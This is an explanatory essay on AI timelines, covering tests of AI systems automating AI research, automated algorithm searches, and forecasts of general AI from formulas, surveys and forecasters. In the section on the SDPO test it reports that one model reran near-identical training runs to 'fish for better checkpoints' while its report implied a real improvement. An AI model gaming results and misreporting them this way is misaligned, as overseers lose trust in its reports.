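The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37, measured against the best expert on each problem. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed in reaching a good solution is therefore improving much faster than their ability to find a better one, and that ability would matter more for a new learning method. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easy checking, which they say could make the test overstate the models' ability.

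In real research, fewer questions have immediate answers. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in actual projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### When agents had to find a new method

Epoch AI has run the most direct test so far of whether AI systems can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to devise a new training technique and compared the results with SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

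OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of SDPO's improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was a way "to fish for better checkpoints", but its report implied that the improvement was real.

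Even GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, didn't match the original technique, though it scored highest by partly rebuilding it. So part of the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea, which is where AI systems have been improving fastest.

In another test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the models. The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed research directions much like those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half the money unspent, even though they repeatedly concluded in their own reviews that the papers weren't good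 enough. The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers and one training technique are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. Epoch AI has tested some of them on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tasks, which range from graphic design to planning research projects. In October the best models averaged 65% of the marks. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but Hong found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

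Reusing ideas is not a serious fault if Patel is right about how AI progresses. Relying on first attempts is worse, because a search for a new learning rule would probably consist mostly of failures. A mathematician working with Claude has a proof checker to reject bad attempts, but someone working on continual learning has to design a test to do this, then make sure the agent doesn't just keep trying until it passes by chance.

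### Algorithms that AI systems have found

Automated searches have nevertheless produced useful algorithms for years. Google and Google DeepMind ran the five searches below. AutoML-Zero, Primer and Lion came from evolutionary searches, in which a computer randomly changes many programs and keeps those that score best. AlphaEvolve uses an LLM to propose the changes instead. DiscoRL trains a neural network that determines what game-playing agents learn from their experience.

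| Search | What it found | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Neural networks trained by backpropagation | Rediscovered a known method from basic mathematical operations |
| Primer (2021) | Small changes to the transformer | A quarter of the training cost for the same quality, at 500 million weights |
| Lion (2023) | A simpler rule for adjusting weights | Up to five times less computing power for one image task |
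| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Faster code for multiplying tables of numbers | 23% faster code, and 1% off Gemini's training time |
| DiscoRL (2025) | A reinforcement learning rule | Beat existing rules on a standard set of Atari games |

Most of these improved a part of the existing approach. Lion, for instance, still needs backpropagation to calculate the slope of the error. It then moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by a running average of recent slopes. AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement is worth a lot of money to Google but doesn't change how Gemini learns.

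AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL are more relevant, since they searched for ways to learn. AutoML-Zero found neural networks and backpropagation without starting from either. But it used very small image tasks on which candidates could fail quickly, and its designers knew that a good answer existed. DiscoRL found a learning rule that outperformed human-designed ones, including on games that weren't part of the search, but its agents still learn by backpropagation. Neither project searched for a system that can keep learning new skills for months without losing its old ones.

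A search keeps only the methods that score well, and the score is often the error after a short training run. A method that learns slowly at first but never stops learning will then be rejected. LLM-guided searches could instead score methods on long sequences of tasks, and the continual learning tests that researchers are now building would suit this purpose.

### Do researchers need the ability they are looking for?

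Patel argued in 2025 that expecting LLMs to discover how to produce lasting learning is circular, because they lack it and good research requires it. Kirgis and colleagues saw this weakness on a small scale when their agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work.

In principle, a searcher can discover a learning algorithm without being capable of lasting learning itself. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm without being able to learn as a brain does, and AutoML-Zero found backpropagation through random changes. But such a searcher needs more attempts to make up for its lack of insight. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. A laboratory has to pay for every training run, so it needs a searcher that learns from its failures.

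People can supply some of that learning. Alpöge carried lessons from one month to the next while working with Claude, and a company can add its research results to the training of its next model. A laboratory could therefore learn continually even if no single version of its model did. This works better for lessons people can write down than for the gradual changes in understanding that Byrnes considers essential.

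Byrnes regards LLMs as research tools, comparable to the programming software that AI researchers already use. He thinks they would help researchers build and test a brain-like system but wouldn't supply the missing insight. The failures with SDPO fit this view, but the Riemann proof fits it less well because Claude supplied one of the important ideas.

AI could bring the date forward considerably even if it never produces the decisive idea. Suppose researchers working at the pace of the early 2020s would finish a successor in 2070, 44 years from now. If AI doubled the speed of the whole search, they would finish in 2048. If half of those 44 years consisted of long trials and large training runs that AI couldn't shorten, doubling the speed of the rest would save only 11 years, and they would finish in 2059.

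## How likely is general AI by the mid-2050s?

Estimates of the chance of general AI by the end of 2056 range from under 10% to over 80%, depending on the method. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about the technology. Much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events or starting from different assumptions about how hard the problem is.

### The waiting-time rule

Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new approach from the time since the last one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a number of years will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects sixteen. He also gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will be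 only three years for the first and five for the second. A simple formula fits these numbers:

chance of an equally large advance within t years = t / (a + t)

Here a is the number of years since the last such advance. The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. If nine years have passed and the next advance comes within three, the whole gap is at most 12 years, so today falls in its last quarter. Under this assumption, the chance of that is 25%.

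| An advance as large as | Years since | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 77% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 65% |
| Backpropagation | 40 | 43% |
| Neural networks themselves | About 70 | 30% |

Alexander doesn't include backpropagation, but it matters to anyone who thinks, like Rich Sutton, that AI needs a new learning rule. The last change of that kind was in 1986. Counting from 1986 instead of 2010 lowers the chance from 65% to 43%, and there is no objective way to decide which date is right.

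The rule also leaves out the time needed to develop a new method after somebody finds it. If scaling up takes five years, as it did between the transformer and ChatGPT, the discovery has to come within 25 years, which only lowers the 77% to 74% and the 30% to 26%. If there is no other advance like the transformer by 2036, the chance of one by 2056 will have fallen further, from 77% to 51%.

Alexander considers the objection that later discoveries are harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. He replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. AI has grown unusually fast and AI systems can now help with research, so he thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests. His argument is reasonable for advances that people can reach by trying many variations. It is less convincing if the next advance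 depends on understanding the brain, because decades of growth in neuroscience have not produced a working theory of the cortex.

### Starting from a more sceptical assumption

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson used similar reasoning to forecast general AI itself. He defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built general AI.

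The simplest version treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, which puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Applied to AI, it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considers this far too optimistic for such an ambitious project, so he replaces the first-year chance of 1/2 with a much smaller one, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is then 1/(N + n). Combining t years gives

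chance of general AI within t years = t / (b + n + t), where b = N − 1

This is the waiting-time rule with a constant added to the denominator. Davidson's central choice for N is 300, so b is 299. At the end of 2020, after 64 failed years, the formula gave 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, for the 16 years to 2036, which matches his result. After 70 failed years, the chance for the next 30 years is 30/(299 + 70 + 30), or about 7.5%.

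This forecast is low almost entirely because of b. With Laplace's starting assumption, b is 1 and the thirty-year chance is 30%, the same as the waiting-time rule gives for an advance as large as neural networks. The 70 years of failure lower the forecast much less. With b = 299 and no failures at all, it would be 9.1%, only slightly more than 7.5%. Davidson also concludes that failure so far is not strong evidence against general AI in the near future. A very low forecast therefore has to come from a belief that the problem was always likely to take centuries.

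He bases N on several comparisons. One is a list of 11 successful, ambitious scientific and technological projects, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he cautiously assumes that a serious field has about a 25% chance of reaching such a goal within a century, which corresponds to N = 300. Another is a set of notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1-in-170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he considers mathematics the least relevant comparison. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and would accept any N from 100 to 1,000. Over the thirty years from 2026, the chance is 15% if N is 100 and 2.7% if N is 1,000.

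Davidson found that assuming general AI needs several independent breakthroughs raised the estimated chance of reaching it by 2036, when the chance of success within the first century was kept at about 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two requirements, and to 6.9% with 100. The additional requirements make success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in later ones. This result depends on not knowing how many breakthroughs are still missing. If several are clearly missing, the chance goes down.

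### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI in 2026 than did in 1975. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial:

| What counts as one trial | Central chance by 2036 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4% | 1–9% |
| A 1% increase in all the research effort so far | 8% | 2–15% |
| A 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run | 15% | 2–22% |

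The second version gives a higher chance because AI research was growing unusually fast. The number of AI papers had risen by about 11% a year, while the total number of researchers in the United States had grown by an average of 4.3%. The third version gives a still higher chance because computing power was becoming cheaper and companies were spending more on it. Davidson gave roughly equal weight to two guesses about the cost of the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The lower guess already looks too low, since developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

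Davidson combined the versions, allowed for the possibility that general AI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives a combined figure of about 11% for 2050.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AI research never had a clear "first trial" to which anyone could sensibly assign a probability. This is a fair criticism of the precise numbers. A bigger limitation is that Davidson deliberately built the model without considering how capable AI systems have become. He meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. Using 7.5% as a final forecast in 2026 would mean treating LLMs, METR's time horizons and AI's recent results in mathematics as irrelevant.

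The 7.5% also doesn't contradict Alexander's much higher figures, because the two methods estimate the chances of different events. Alexander's rule is about an advance of a certain size, which might improve AI greatly without making it general, while Davidson's method is about general AI, reached by any route. A 65% chance of an advance as large as deep learning would be consistent with a 7.5% chance of general AI if current methods had no chance of producing it and only about one such advance in nine was enough.

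### What AI researchers expected

Surveys take in more evidence than either formula because respondents can consider anything they know. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, conducted by the research project AI Impacts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the forecast for automating every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116.

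Those dates are 69 years apart, yet the questions are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The wording still moved the date from before 2056 to long after it, perhaps because people picture separate abilities when they read about tasks and a whole surgeon or teacher when they read about occupations.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 50. None of these answers gives the date when the chance reaches 50%, so that date comes from the fitted curve. A curve that assumes a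 constant yearly chance and matches the last answer reaches 50% after 80 years, whereas one shaped like the waiting-time rule takes 93.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate.

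### A panel of experts in 2026

The most useful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up with more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" who have predicted well in the past, and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

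Its definition of general AI is demanding. A commercial system must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the test covers only output, so a model with fixed weights and excellent notes could in principle pass, as it could under OpenAI's definition.

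The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives about a 60% chance by 2056, and multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 48%. This calculation combines medians from separate answers, so it may not match any single expert's view. The superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier date, 2047.

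The experts were predicting when the panel would agree, which could be later than when the system arrives. The delay might be substantial, because Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang have already declared that general AI has arrived while many researchers disagree. Critics complained about an earlier LEAP question that also asked people to predict the panel's opinion, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report in response, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

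The survey round also took place before the autumn's results in mathematics, and one of its short-term forecasts was nearly reached before the round closed. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

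### Have forecasters been too slow?

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and not by much. Todd joined the LEAP panel in 2025 and, like most of its members, underestimated progress, expecting AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. That forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

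This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much. The forecasts that proved too slow were mainly about benchmarks and company revenue. Todd judges that forecasters who expected little effect on economic output and employment by now were right. Some optimistic predictions about continual learning, including Sholto Douglas's for 2026, have done badly. People who underestimated progress in mathematics haven't necessarily underestimated progress towards a system that learns on the job.

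Forecasting platforms give much earlier dates than the surveys. In spring 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, where anyone can make predictions, had a combined estimate that the first general AI system would arrive in August 2032. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of earlier AI forecasts, reports a February estimate from Metaculus of a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It also reports an estimate of about 28% by 2030 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record.

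The Metaculus question requires a system to pass a long conversation test against people trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions, and score well on set tests of knowledge and programming. LEAP doesn't include a physical task, but it requires the system to match leading professionals in every office job. Because the requirements differ, the gap of almost 20 years between the two median dates doesn't only reflect disagreement about the speed of progress.

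### Individual forecasts

Individual researchers are even further apart:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
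| Steven Byrnes | June 2025 | General AI | "Probably" in 5 to 25 years |
| Yarrow Bouchard | November 2025 | General AI | Less than 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034 |

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI might progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Their main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

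Such a surprise could mean that AI is moving much faster than they thought. It is also a reason to be cautious about the new forecast, because the model behind it had just failed badly and METR's estimate is itself uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, rightly points out that METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, so its report can't settle whether an automated AI researcher could quickly produce a system that surpasses experts in everything else. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt that it could, because developers would still have to collect data from fields outside AI.

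Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also changed his mind and now expects very rapid progress very soon, but that many sceptics remain. Unlike most forecasts about general AI, the one from Lifland and colleagues can be clearly tested within about a year.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives a range of 2030 to 2050 for general AI, adding "but who knows really". He is one of the firmest critics of LLMs and expects general AI to come from a brain-like design instead, so his range shows that someone can think a replacement is needed without expecting a long wait.

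Bouchard gives no figure for the 2050s. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard writes that the necessary knowledge might come soon or might take "much longer than 100 years". That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the very low probability Bouchard gives for the years to 2034. Davidson's sceptical formula, which uses no information about AI except that it hasn't succeeded yet, gives 9/(299 + 69 + 9), or 2.4%, for the same nine years, which is over 100 times Bouchard's figure. To justify the difference, Bouchard would need strong evidence that nobody will find the missing ideas in that time, but the essay's arguments are mostly about scaling.

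### Combining the chances

A forecast for 2056 has to allow for two routes, because current methods might be enough and, if they aren't, a successor might be. The total chance is

P = s + (1 − s) × f × w

Here s is the chance that current methods lead to general AI by 2056. If they don't, f is the chance that researchers find a successor and scale it up in time, and w is the chance that the successor is general. The two cases below use illustrative values. The waiting-time rule gives f a value of 0.3 for an advance as large as neural networks and 0.77 for one as large as the transformer. The values of s and w are judgements.

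| Case | s | f | w | Through current methods | Through a successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10% | 13.5% | About 24% |
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 60% | 21.6% | About 82% |

A sceptic about scaling, such as someone in the majority of the AAAI survey, might choose the lower value of s. Lifland and colleagues would presumably go above the higher one, since they give current methods a 35–65% chance before 2028 alone. Replacing one input at a time with its value from the other case shows how much each matters:

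| Input replaced | Sceptical total, originally 24% | Optimistic total, originally 82% |
|---|---|---|
| s, current methods suffice | 66% | 59% |
| f, a successor arrives in time | 45% | 68% |
| w, the successor proves general | 29% | 75% |

The chance that current methods suffice makes the most difference in both cases. New evidence is also arriving faster on this input than on the others, so forecasts of general AI may change a lot within a few years even if nobody makes progress on a successor.

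The formula helps check whether a view is consistent. Someone who accepts 7.5% as the total can't give current methods more than a 7.5% chance, even if they think a successor is very unlikely. Byrnes sets s at practically zero, so his total is roughly f × w. If f and w were equal, each would have to be about 0.71 to make general AI more likely than not by 2056. LEAP's rough 48% doesn't require extreme assumptions, since s = 0.3, f = 0.5 and w = 0.5 give 47.5%.

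Choosing f and w separately would be a mistake, because small advances come more often but a large one is more likely to remove whatever is holding AI back. Suppose an advance like the transformer has a 77% chance of arriving and a 30% chance of being enough, while one as large as neural networks has a 30% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of being enough. The chance of both arriving and being enough is then 23% for the small advance and 24% for the large one. Several advances like the transformer could also arrive within thirty years. If three did, each with an independent 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 66%.

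Both s and f also have to allow for wars, economic crises and deliberate limits on AI, which most technical forecasts leave out. A 10% chance that governments stop the necessary research until after 2056 would reduce the optimistic total from 82% to 73%.

A replacement for today's neural networks accounts for 13.5 percentage points of the sceptic's total chance of general AI and 21.6 points of the optimist's. These shares differ much less than the totals do, because confidence in current methods raises the overall chance but makes a successor less likely to be the route. A successor's chance is highest, at 49%, when the sceptic's doubts about current methods are combined with the optimist's hopes for new ones. The opposite combination gives 6%.
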